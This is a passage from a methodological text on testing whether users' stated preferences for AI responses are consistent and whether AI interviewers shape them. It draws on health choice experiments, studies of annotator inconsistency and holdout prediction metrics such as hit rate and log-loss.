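Elena has the strongest preferences. She does better than Ana on the first four tests and much worse on the last.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a person chooses option A with probability $p$, and the errors on the two occasions are independent. She picks A both times with probability $p^2$ and B both times with probability $(1-p)^2$, so

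$$P(\text{same answer}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Szinay and colleagues note that an inconsistent answer to a repeated question does not violate random utility theory. The theory predicts such answers, and more of them when the options are close in utility. Even someone with a clear preference, who picks A 80% of the time, gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time.

Heidenreich, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences of patients for benefits and risks of insomnia medications*, asked 602 patients in two drug trials to choose between sleeping pills with seven attributes. After 12 tasks, they repeated the third one, and 21% of the patients changed their choice. If all patients were equally consistent, each chose their preferred pill 88% of the time. In Seghieri, Mengoni and Nuti (2013), *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, a telephone survey about primary care in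 Tuscany, only 11% of 3,263 people changed their answer to a repeated question. In other surveys the researchers cite, between 1% and 25% did. The rate in Tuscany may have been lower than among the insomnia patients because the survey was easier, not because people were more careful. The options had only three attributes, and people answered only four questions, so some may have remembered their first answer.

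The formula also assumes that the entire random part of utility is redrawn each time a question is asked. A person's wavering does vary between repetitions, but the effect of anything the researcher left out of the model stays the same when the same two texts appear again. People can therefore repeat their choices more often than the fitted model predicts.

Carla's almost random choices could come from distraction or from an attribute the researcher left out, such as whether a response has sources. Ordinary choices can't distinguish these explanations, but repeated questions can help. If she is distracted, she will give the same answer to a repeated question only about half the time, whereas if she always picks the response with sources, she will pick the same one again. If her answers usually match but the estimated weights are small, this suggests that the list of attributes is incomplete,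 provided that she isn't just remembering her answers.

### An option that nobody should choose

Researchers often add a choice task with a dominated option, which is worse on at least one attribute and better on none. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, for instance, includes one such task for every eight ordinary ones.

*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 choice experiments published in 2015. Twenty-eight tested whether people would choose a dominated option, and researchers supplied the results for 14 of these. Between 0% and 21% of people chose the dominated option, depending on the study. The rate exceeded 10% in only one study, in which neither option actually dominated the other.

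Other studies report similar rates. In the insomnia study, 95% of patients passed. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* (Rockers, Jaskiewicz and colleagues, 2012), 5% of medical students, 8% of nursing students, 3% of pharmacy students and 6% of laboratory students chose a dominated job. In *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease* (Hazlewood, Pokharel and colleagues, 2020), none of 155 patients failed either of two tests, but those tests were warm-up questions, so they can't show whether patients were still paying attention later.

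Tervonen and colleagues also used the logit model and each study's estimated weights to predict how many people would choose the dominated option. Fewer people chose it than predicted in seven of 14 tests, about as many in five, and more in two. Failure rates were often lower than predicted probably because the logit model assumes equally large errors in every task, while people can spot a dominated option without weighing one attribute against another. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that someone answers harder questions carefully.

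For Ana, the predicted rate is 17% if the dominated response is worse on both length and style, but 40% if it is worse only on style, so a developer should make the difference as large as possible. The predicted rate also helps to interpret failures. Tervonen and colleagues suggest that many failures despite a low predicted rate indicate inattention during the test. If the predicted rate is high too, the survey or the test question may be badly designed. In one study, the predicted rate was 49% even for the most extreme pair of options, because the estimated weights were close to zero.

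Together, the dominated-option and repeated-question tests give a rough estimate of how many people were guessing. A guesser passes the dominated-option test half the time, so if all the insomnia patients who failed it were guessing, about 10% of the sample guessed. Of the 21% of patients who changed their answer to the repeated question, guessers would account for 5 percentage points. The other 90% of patients would account for the remaining 16 points, which is what we would expect if they chose their preferred pill about 90% of the time. Most of the inconsistency in that study may therefore come from patients who had a preference but did not always choose it.

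### Contradictions between different questions

Monotonicity across tasks means that improving an option, or making its rival worse, should not make a person stop choosing it. Ana dislikes length, so if she picks a 60-word technical response over a 160-word plain one, she should also pick it over a 260-word plain one. This test needs no special questions if the survey already contains suitable pairs. It applies only to people who pick the short response in the first question, because anyone who picks the long one can answer the second question either way without being inconsistent.

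Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The three choices between pairs can be answered in eight ways, two of which are circular, so someone choosing at random fails 25% of the time. Ana fails 19% of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes her from someone who isn't reading the questions. Only three of the results that Johnson and colleagues received included a transitivity test, and none showed any failures. This is encouraging, but it could mean only that the options were far apart in value.

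### Always the same side, always the same attribute

Someone who always picks the response on the same side may not be reading. If the survey randomizes the sides, a person's tastes don't affect the result of this test. Someone who is reading would still pick the same side every time by chance about 6% of the time over five questions and 0.2% over ten, so the test is of little use in a very short interview.

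People can also favor one position without always choosing it. The Crohn's disease survey had 13 tasks with three options each, and no patient picked the same position more than nine times. If all 155 patients had chosen at random, about four would have picked one position at least nine times, so there is no sign that patients favored a position.

Always choosing by one attribute is harder to interpret. In the same survey, 15 patients (9.6%) always picked the treatment with the best level of one attribute. Seven always avoided prednisone, five avoided a rare risk of cancer, two chose the best chance of remission, and one avoided possible blood or liver problems. In Tuscany, 11% of respondents always chose by one attribute and had also ranked it as the most important. Only one of the 485 Ugandan students always chose by one attribute.

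People who always choose by one attribute may be using a shortcut to avoid difficult comparisons, or they may just care a great deal about that attribute. Elena would accept a longer response if the gain in style were large enough, but in 35% of surveys with ten tasks from the combined design, she picks the shorter response every time. To test for a shortcut, a developer can ask her to choose between two responses, one slightly shorter and the other much better in style. If she still picks the shorter one, a shortcut becomes more likely.

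### Removing people who fail

Some researchers delete the answers of people who fail these tests. The best reason is that guesses pull the estimated weights towards zero. If 10% of users guess and the rest are like Ana, the share who pick a short response over a long one falls from 77% to 74%, and the estimated weight falls from 1.2 to 1.05.

However, deletion also removes people who were answering properly. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* evaluates these tests with two measures used for medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of careless people who fail a test, and specificity is the share of careful people who pass it. If careless people answer by coin toss, the repeat test in the table has a sensitivity of 50% and, for people like Ana, a specificity of only 57%. The dominated-option test has the same sensitivity and a specificity of 83%.

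In 2006, Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere argued against deletion in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*. In the subtitle, they ask whether researchers who delete such answers are investigating preferences or imposing them. Tervonen and colleagues agree that failing a dominance test should not automatically exclude someone, because people with poor reading or number skills may fail more often. Excluding them could bias the results and make the findings less applicable to the wider population.

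Deleting inconsistent users also favors people with strong preferences. Suppose half of all users are like Elena and half are like David, whose weights are 1 for short and 0.5 for plain. A developer asks three questions twice, each offering a choice between a short technical response and a long plain one, and keeps only users who answer every question the same way both times. About 35% of users like Elena pass, but only 15% of users like David. The share of users like David falls from 50% to 30%, and the average weight for short rises from 2 to 2.4, although everyone answered honestly.

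Excluding people who fail these tests has often made little difference. Of the 28 studies with a dominance test in Tervonen and colleagues' review, 46% excluded people, sometimes based on several tests combined. Ten studies checked whether exclusion affected the model, and none found that it did. This suggests that population averages change little when few people fail, which is also a reason to keep those people in the data.

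The insomnia, Ugandan and smoking-app studies all kept all respondents in their analyses. Szinay and colleagues also recommend reporting test failures so that readers can judge the likely bias. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, say that no standard exists for how many failures make a person's data unacceptable, or for how choice models should account for those failures.

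The developer of a personalized reward model cannot drop a user who fails, and can only give her answers less weight.

### Do annotators' ratings reflect preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should use consistency tests to check whether the human judgments used to train AI systems reflect preferences at all. They say developers should do this before deciding how to combine people's judgments or fitting a reward model to one person. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

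Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets that use rating scales of about 100 points. Participants rate language-model responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 similar pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

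They then looked more closely at 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given different ratings to exactly the same response from the same model, and sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Rating the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | Rating a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
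| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the response or misunderstands the task | Rating a response that only repeated the prompt 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person cares about the issue but has not made up their mind | Rating a response that agreed with a political opinion 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

These examples show that some people rate the same text very differently. It is much less clear how common this is.

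One reason is the 15-point threshold, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's ratings. They say it indicates more than ordinary noise. But if the changes are normally distributed around zero, 32% of them will be larger than one standard deviation, so a rate of 35.7% is close to what ordinary noise would produce. In a check on a larger set of pairs, they used each person's own standard deviation instead. The share of inconsistent pairs in PRISM was 46% with a threshold of one standard deviation and 21% with two.

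Many of the pairs were also not true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other cases, the person may have liked one response more than the other. In the larger set of PRISM pairs, about 55% were inconsistent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical, probably because many of the pairs compared different responses to one prompt. Without knowing how many true repeats received similar ratings, we cannot calculate a failure rate like the 21% in the insomnia study.

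The PluriHarms result comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. The other three pairs are better evidence. In one of them, both prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, in different words, and one person rated them 100 and 0. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. For the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of people rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points, but a single researcher had decided which prompt was milder, and people could reasonably disagree.

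The four categories also depend on judgment. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The researchers decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 57% is a share of 44 failures and does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

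Ratings can also change without changing any choice. Suppose Ana rates a short response 80 and a long one 50, and a week later rates them 60 and 30. Both ratings have fallen by 20 points, so the test counts two inconsistencies, but she prefers the short response both times. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same preference from either week. Conversely, two close ratings can swap order without either moving by the 15 points the test requires to count an inconsistency.

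Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of prompts rated by the same person. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

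That conclusion is doubtful. Prompts about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, so a person whose ratings vary may be distinguishing between them well. A person who rates nearly everything on a theme close to 100 has little room to vary, which could explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. The labels came from simulated panels of five annotators, with a cutoff of 50 points, so almost any change to the pool would change some labels. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 labels, but using only the less consistent half also changed 11. Removing a random half would show how many changes to expect by chance.

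Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain annotators' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on wording and content. They say even a small set of repeated questions would help, in reply to the objection that repeats cost too much. They also say human feedback remains central to safety training and personalization, although some people expect it to matter less as AI systems learn from answers that a computer can check. They concede that it is unknown how common the problem is and how much it affects trained models. They did not train a reward model, so they have no evidence that filtering would improve one.

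The most important objection is that a better model of noise could handle all this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four categories need different treatment, and that a model of random noise cannot correct a systematic effect of wording or order. They are right about systematic effects, but a choice model can handle non-attitudes. If Ana doesn't care which of two greetings she gets, she will pick each about half the time, and the estimated difference in reward will correctly be close to zero.

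Removing inconsistent answers can even make a reward model worse. Suppose a developer asks every question twice and keeps only the questions a user answers the same way both times. If she prefers A with probability $p$, the odds of A among the remaining answers are

$$\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Squaring the odds doubles the log-odds, so every estimated difference in reward is twice as large as it should be. A user who picks A 80% of the time appears to pick it 94% of the time. The inconsistent answers show that her preference is moderate, so the developer should keep both answers to every question.

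### Which tests work for free text

The repeated-question test can be used on AI responses without any changes. A developer shows a user the same two responses again and compares her choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items in between, so that people don't remember their answers. Most preference interviews are shorter than that, so the repeat may have to come in a later session, when a different answer could also mean that the user has changed her mind. How often her repeated choices agree limits how accurately any model can predict them.

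A developer can also repeat the question with new texts that have the same attributes. *Nine Tests for Assessing Validity of a Discrete-Choice Experiment*, by Janssen and Bridges, includes a similar check called parallel-forms reliability. If users repeat their choice 85% of the time with identical texts but only 60% of the time with new ones, something outside the list of attributes is probably affecting their choices. One user won't answer enough repeats to show this reliably, but a developer can pool results from many users.

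Swapping the order of the responses is equally easy, and it detects a bias that an exact repeat would miss. In the earlier example, Ana prefers the long plain response to the short technical one by 0.8, but leans towards whichever response comes first by 1.6. She picks the short technical response 69% of the time when it comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. If it comes first both times, she agrees with herself 57% of the time, which looks like random inconsistency. If the order is swapped, she picks the same text only 34% of the time. Independent errors alone cannot push expected agreement below 50%, so a rate this low over many questions is strong evidence of a position effect.

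The same-side test needs only a log of where each response appeared. Testing for choices based on one attribute and testing for monotonicity both require coded texts. Monotonicity is also less straightforward here than in a medical survey, where less risk is always better. Ana may prefer a 60-word response to a 160-word one, but she wouldn't necessarily prefer 10 words to 60.

Dominated options are the hardest to adapt, because one response has to be worse on every attribute for the user taking the test. The Tuscan researchers similarly could not plan dominated options, because people disagreed about whether they would rather see their own doctor or a team, and so no level of that attribute was best for everyone. The Ugandan study used only attributes with a clear order to check for dominated jobs.

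Tastes in AI responses differ at least as much. In the population described earlier, 80% of users like short responses and 20% like long ones. If a developer treats the long response as dominated, about 34% of users will choose it and fail the test. Almost half of those users will be people who like long responses and chose what they wanted. The developer could first estimate each user's weights and then write a response that should be worse for that user. But a user who chose it might do so because the estimate was wrong, so this would test the estimate as much as the user.

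A response with an obvious fault makes a safer dominated option than one with a factual error. The fault could be that it answers a different question, breaks off mid-sentence or only repeats the prompt. With a factual error, a user who doesn't know who the president of South Africa is can read both responses carefully and still choose the wrong one.

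## Whether the interviewer shapes the answers

A user can pass every consistency test with a preference that the interview created. Suppose Ana has never thought about whether an assistant should give its sources, and the interviewer asks, "How important is it to you that you can check the facts?" Saying it isn't important would sound careless, so she says it is very important. From then on she picks the response with sources, even when a question is repeated. Her answers are consistent, but she might not have cared about sources if the interviewer had started with a different question.

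Printed questionnaires influence people too, through the attributes they include and the order of the questions. But everyone gets the same questionnaire, and other researchers can check it for leading questions. A language model can give each person a different interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), for example, a language model covered the same ten topics with everyone but worded the ten opening questions afresh for each participant, then asked three to five follow-up questions that quoted the participant's answers.

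These differences matter most for personalization. If a questionnaire makes everybody value sources a little more, a developer can still see that Ana values them more than Ben does. But if only Ana's interviewer mentioned sources, the apparent difference between the two users may come from their interviews. Maximum-likelihood estimation does not solve this, because it can handle questions that depend on earlier answers only if the user's weights stay the same throughout the interview.

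The interviewer can also change between users. The one-hour interviews used DeepSeek-R1 for the first group of participants and DeepSeek-V4 for the second, because R1 was no longer available. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had prepared their instructions for GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out. With the same instructions, GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions, so they kept GPT-4o.

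*SparkMe* (2026) judges AI interviewers by whether they ask leading questions, which it defines as questions that introduce new content, contain presuppositions or evaluate the person's answer. Such questions are a useful warning sign, but every choice task introduces new content, so a developer also needs to measure whether the interviewer's words change what people choose.

### A true statement that changed later choices

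*Guidance or Misdirection?* measured this in a choice experiment with 626 heart failure patients. A practice question offered two implantable devices, both with risks and no benefits, or no device. More than half (340) chose a device. A random half of these patients then saw a message saying that the device would not help with daily activities but carried a risk of death or complications. Those who saw it could change their answer, but 71% still chose a device.

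All 340 patients went on to eight ordinary choice tasks. Of those who had seen the message, 73% chose "No Device" at least once, compared with 58% of the others. The average predicted probability of choosing it rose from 9.6% to 18.0%. The patients' choices also became less consistent, with an error scale about 25% lower. A drop of that size would reduce Ana's probability of choosing a short response over a long one from 77% to 71%.

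The message was true, and the researchers had good reason to expect it to help, because in three of six pretest interviews participants had chosen a device and then said the choice was a mistake. The researchers suggest that the message may have made some patients second-guess themselves. An AI interviewer that points out a contradiction in Ana's answers could have the same effect.

The effect also varied widely around the average. In a model with three groups of patients, the message hardly affected the consistency of the largest group (63% of patients). It reduced the error scale by 82% in a second group (21%) and raised it by 65% in the smallest (16%).

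Because the researchers assigned the message at random, they can be confident that it caused the overall changes. They can be less sure how much of the change was in taste and how much in scale. Their main model let the message affect only the weight on "No Device" and the error scale. If the message also changed how much patients cared about particular risks or benefits, some of that change could appear in the estimates as a change in consistency.

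### Why comparing survey modes is not enough

*Mode and Frame Matter* gave the same choice experiment about pharmacies to two internet panels, a postal sample and people interviewed at home. Among respondents who said they ignored at least one attribute, about 11% of those on the internet ignored the cost, compared with 24% of those interviewed in person and 20% of those who answered by post. As shares of all respondents in each group, the figures were about 3%, 8% and 10%, in the same order. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected interviewers to keep people more engaged.

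Willingness to pay also differed. People interviewed at home would pay £12.46 for a visit that helped them understand their symptoms, compared with £16.87 for those surveyed by post and £8.07 and £10.27 for those in the two internet panels.

Each survey mode had its own sample, so these differences cannot be attributed to the interviewers. *Mode and Frame Matter* combined modes and samples to reflect how researchers normally use them. Even the two internet panels, which answered the same questionnaire online, differed in willingness to pay by a statistically significant £2.20. Comparing users of a chatbot with users of a web form would have the same problem unless the developer assigned people to them at random.

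### What studies of AI interviewers have measured

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly evaluated automated interviewing by its output, such as how informative the answers are. A detailed answer can still reflect the interviewer's suggestions.

Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 people to a survey without follow-up questions or to one of two chatbots. One chatbot asked people to explain or clarify their answers. On two opinion questions, this raised the share of specific answers by about 51 percentage points and the share of answers that gave reasons by about 38. People rated the experience only slightly worse, but 2% to 3% more dropped out at the first question.

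The other chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person whether it had understood. When people explained their view of the economy, they accepted 96% of the chatbot's categories, while human coders agreed with only 67%. If the coders were right, people accepted at least 29 out of every 33 wrong categories. People may know better than a coder what they meant, but coders decided that between 10% and 40% of answers, depending on the question, fitted none of the categories, and people said so less than 5% of the time. Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to say yes.

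The chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, and a current model would probably choose better categories. People would then have fewer errors to accept, but their agreement wouldn't be better evidence. If an interviewer tells Ana, "It sounds like you prefer a plain style", and she agrees, the developer should still check this against her choices.

*Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on 399 employees of a technology company. One always asked the same follow-up questions, while the other two used GPT-3.5 to write them. Participants were more satisfied with the generated questions, but in a sample of 39 conversations their answers were no richer or more specific.

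The GPT-3.5 chatbots sometimes gave their own opinions. One told a participant that it completely agreed that AI should not show any bias. This often happened when the chatbot acknowledged an answer, and such acknowledgments also make it seem attentive. One participant felt manipulated when the chatbot claimed to have enjoyed the conversation. Another complained that the chatbot's summary missed an important point even after two reminders. In the OPEN experiment, some participants said the chatbot repeated itself or had its own agenda. These complaints are useful, but they can only reveal influence that people notice.

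In Wuttke and colleagues' study, 571 people in Germany completed an AI interview about migration, by voice or text, and then a standard survey on the same subject. They rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and a large majority said the interview captured their views much better than the survey did. But many would prefer a standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Effort is a likely reason, because typed answers became shorter after about ten turns. People who had chosen to speak strongly preferred the interview.

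These ratings come only from people who finished, and dropout was highest among those who had to use voice. They also can't show whether the interview changed anyone's views on migration, because everyone took the survey after the interview. Wuttke and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the interview and survey in future studies.

### Reflection before judgment

There is a good argument that an interviewer should influence the answers. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on a writing tool, draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's view that people often construct preferences when they face a choice. A writer may not know they want a warmer message until someone mentions warmth. On this view, Ana had no existing preference about sources that the interviewer could distort, and the question helped her form one. Leaving sources out would not be neutral either, because she might never think of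 them.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system called IRDA on this idea. The user names a value, such as respect, and comments on several examples of an AI agent's behaviour, chosen to be as varied as possible. GPT-3.5 proposes features the user may be relying on and suggests others to consider. The user explains whether each feature matters and can revise earlier comments. Next, the system asks about the example whose classification is most uncertain. The finished reward model is a language model that takes the whole conversation as input and classifies whether new behaviour fits the user's definition.

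In the first study, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for an agent that collects apples in a small grid, where other agents have their own orchards. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 new cases. The researchers compared IRDA with a similar language-model method that lacked the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels.

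| Method | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Dilemmas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network for the whole group | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both studies, although the size of the gain on the dilemmas is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 points). With only four to six examples per person, IRDA beat the neural networks on respect, where people disagreed more, but not on the dilemmas.

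However, the accuracy figures cannot show whether the dialogue clarified people's preferences or changed them, because participants gave all their labels after it. Suppose GPT-3.5 suggests that a respectful agent should pick up garbage, and a participant adopts the idea and labels the cases accordingly. IRDA then predicts the labels well because the suggestion is in the transcript, and a method without access to that part of the conversation does worse. The result would be the same if the participant had always cared about garbage and the suggestion only helped them say so.

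Interviews after the first study indicate that the system's suggestions helped some participants refine their definition and led others to consider new perspectives, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues argue that reflection helped even people with fixed opinions, which would mean it improves communication. That is plausible, but they do not report separate accuracy figures for those people.

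More consistent answers would not settle whether the interviewer shapes them, because people can also be consistent about a new preference. *Guidance or Misdirection?* cites an earlier experiment in which extra time to think made people's choices more consistent but also changed the weights they gave to the attributes.

A more informative test would give users different suggestions and check whether they reach the same preferences. One interviewer could mention that bullet points make a response easier to scan, and another that they break up the reasoning. If users' later choices follow whichever remark they heard, the interviewer is creating the preference. If both groups give bullet points similar weight, and that weight differs from the one given by users who never discussed them, reflection is probably responsible. The developer should also repeat the choices a few weeks later without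 the remarks. A preference that has disappeared by then is a poor basis for a reward model, though one that lasts could still have come from the interviewer.

### Randomizing the interviewer

The general test is to randomly assign users to different interviewers, opening questions or suggested attributes, and then give everyone the same choice tasks. The developer prepares the texts for these tasks in advance so that the interviewer cannot affect them. Any systematic difference between the groups' choices must then come from the interviews.

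Suppose all users start with Ana's weights of 1.2 for short and 0.4 for plain. One interviewer opens with a question about length, which has no effect. Another opens with a question about style, which could either double the weight on plain style or confuse users and halve their error scale.

| Task | After the length question | After the style question: plain matters more | After the style question: choices are noisier |
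|---|---|---|---|
| Short against long, same style | 77% | 77% | 65% |
| Plain against technical, same length | 60% | 69% | 55% |
| Short and technical against long and plain | 69% | 60% | 60% |

The percentages are the shares of users who pick the response named first. In the last task, both kinds of influence reduce the share from 69% to 60%, so the developer needs the other tasks to tell them apart. A model for all the tasks together is

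$$V = e^{\alpha g}\,(\beta + \delta g)^{\top}x$$

where $g$ is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, $\delta$ is the change in each weight, and $\alpha$ is the change in the logarithm of the error scale. As with Ben and Carla, the choices cannot separate $\delta$ from $\alpha$ if every weight can change, so the developer has to assume that at least one weight stayed the same. The best candidate is the weight on an attribute that neither interviewer mentioned. Without such an assumption, the developer can still compare the ratios of the weights.

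This test needs many users, but each has to answer only a few questions. If each user answers once, a developer needs about 430 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 69% in the second task, and far more to detect a smaller effect.

Comparing two interviewers cannot reveal an influence they share. A third group should therefore do an unrelated task of about the same length instead of the interview, so that its members are as tired as the others when they make their choices. The developer should also compare how widely the weights vary within each group. An interviewer who asks people to defend their first answer might make those who like short responses favor them more, and do the same for those who like long ones. The average weight could then stay the same while individual users' weights, which a personalized reward model needs, change a great deal.

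Dropout can undo the randomization. If one interviewer drives away people who dislike typing, the remaining users may prefer longer responses for reasons unrelated to what the interviewer said. The developer should report dropout for each group and offer the fixed choice tasks to everyone who started the interview, including those who left early.

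## Predicting choices that were kept out of the fit

Even if the interviewer has not led Ana, the resulting model may fail to predict her choices. Holdout prediction tests for this directly. Ana makes some extra choices, the developer leaves them out of the estimation, and then checks how well the model predicts them. The test needs only predictions, so it can compare a logit model with a language model that has read a transcript and has no preference weights.

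### Which choices to hold out

*Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies* (Orme, 2015) advises market researchers to avoid holdout tasks with dominated options, which are too easy to predict, or with equally attractive options, whose shares even a random predictor would get right. With three options, shares of about 50%, 30% and 20% are a good target. The options should also overlap on important attributes. If Ana insists on short responses and each task contains only one short response, a model can predict all her choices without knowing which styles she likes. Orme recommends spreading the holdout tasks through the survey, for example in positions 4, 8 and 12 of 16, because people's first answers are the noisiest.

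The number of holdout tasks needed depends on what the developer wants to compare. *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?* (Chrzan, 2015) simulated people choosing tablet computers, using weights estimated from 620 real respondents. Chrzan added a non-linear effect and an interaction to the simulated people's preferences, then compared the correct model, which included both, with one that included neither. When the added effects were medium-sized, the correct model had the higher hit rate 76% of the time with two holdout tasks, 87% with five and 97% with fifteen. When the effects were small, it had the higher hit rate only 68% of the time, even with twenty tasks.

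In that simulation, 310 people answered every task. A hit rate measured on one user's answers is much less precise. If a model's true hit rate for Ana is 70%, the rate over 15 holdout tasks could easily fall anywhere from 47% to 93%. Developers therefore have to pool results from many users, even when each user has a separate model.

If the interview is adaptive, the holdout tasks must come from outside it. Suppose a developer holds out the last question of each interview. One interviewer ends by asking David to choose between a short technical response and a long plain one, and another ends with a choice between a short plain response and a long technical one. A model with exactly David's weights would have a hit rate of 62% on the first question and 82% on the second, only because the second choice is easier to predict.

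Holding out random questions from an adaptive interview can also reveal the held-out answers. For example, an interviewer might ask a second short-or-long question only of users who picked the long response the first time. If the developer holds out the first answer, the presence of the second question reveals it. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* uses a likelihood argument to justify ignoring the adaptive rule in conjoint analysis, but that argument applies only to estimating weights, not to testing predictions. The OPEN experiment avoided both problems because the researchers prepared its 15 test pairs separately.

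Developers also have to decide whether to hold out tasks, people or both. Testing a model on new choices by the same people whose answers were used to fit it can give it a better score for learning the quirks of that sample. Sawtooth Software's *Specifying Fixed or Holdout Tasks* therefore favors testing on new tasks from new respondents. This doesn't require extra questions. A researcher can make, say, six versions of a survey, fit the model to the answers from people who took five of them, predict the answers to the sixth, and repeat until each version has served as the test.

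A personalized reward model needs a combination of these tests, because it can't personalize anything for a user who has given no answers. The developer should set some users aside and fit the population model to the rest. For each user set aside, the developer reveals a few choices to the system and predicts the others. Predictions made before any choices are revealed test the population model, and any improvement as choices are revealed measures what the system learns about the person. The holdout tasks should use new texts, since a model could otherwise do well by memorizing that people liked a particular paragraph.

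### Hit rate, log-loss and predicted shares

The hit rate is the share of holdout choices in which the person picks the option that the model considers most likely. Tests of reward models usually call it accuracy. It ignores how confident the model was. Log-loss takes this into account. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose in task $i$, then over $n$ tasks

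$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln q_i$$

Lower is better. A model that always gives two options 50% each has a log-loss of 0.693.

Suppose two models predict the same ten choices by Ana, and both get seven right. One assigns a probability of 70% to the option it predicts each time, and the other assigns 99%.

| Score | Model that says 70% | Model that says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
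| Log-loss | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Mean hit probability | 58% | 70% |

The overconfident model is right as often as the other model, but its log-loss is much worse than that of a coin toss. This matters if an assistant has to decide whether it has enough information about Ana to stop asking questions.

Mean hit probability is the average of $q_i$. *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025), a software package for analysing holdout tasks, includes it alongside the hit rate and several measures of error in predicted shares. It is a poor measure for checking confidence because it favours the overconfident model in the table. Whenever an option has a better than even chance of being chosen, assigning that option a probability of 1 raises a model's expected mean hit probability.

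Rescaling a model's log-odds can fix a bad log-loss. For example, multiplying the second model's log-odds by 0.18 turns every 99% prediction into 70%. Orme recommends a similar adjustment when a model overpredicts the most popular options. A developer should fit the multiplier on separate choices and report the log-loss before and after rescaling, to show whether the model has learned the wrong preferences or only the wrong scale.

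Accuracy and AUC can also disagree. *ConjointNet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network with a linear conjoint model, holding out about 30% of the data. For choices between cars, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 68.8%, but the AUC rose only from 0.659 to 0.661. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case, so it does not depend on the cutoff used to separate them. The network may therefore have gained accuracy mostly from a better cutoff. On a dataset of moral dilemmas, both scores rose by about 0.07, which is better evidence that the network had learned something new.

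Market researchers often want to know how many people will buy a product, so they measure the average difference between the predicted and actual share of each option. This measure is of little use for personalization. In the earlier population where 80% of users like short responses and 20% like long ones, about 66% choose a short response over a long one. A model that predicts 66% for every user gets the share right but doesn't distinguish users who like short responses from those who like long ones.

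### The best hit rate anyone could achieve

People sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again, and no model can predict these random changes, so a hit rate of 75% may be poor or close to the best possible. Repeating questions gives a rough estimate of the best possible hit rate. Let $p$ be the probability that a person picks their more likely option in a two-option task, and let $m = 2p - 1$, which runs from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a certain choice. If the errors are independent, the person gives the same answer twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = (1+m^2)/2$. The best possible predictor always names the more likely option and is right with probability $p = (1+m)/2$.

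People and tasks differ, so we have to average. Let $r$ be the average agreement between repeated answers and $h$ the best possible hit rate:

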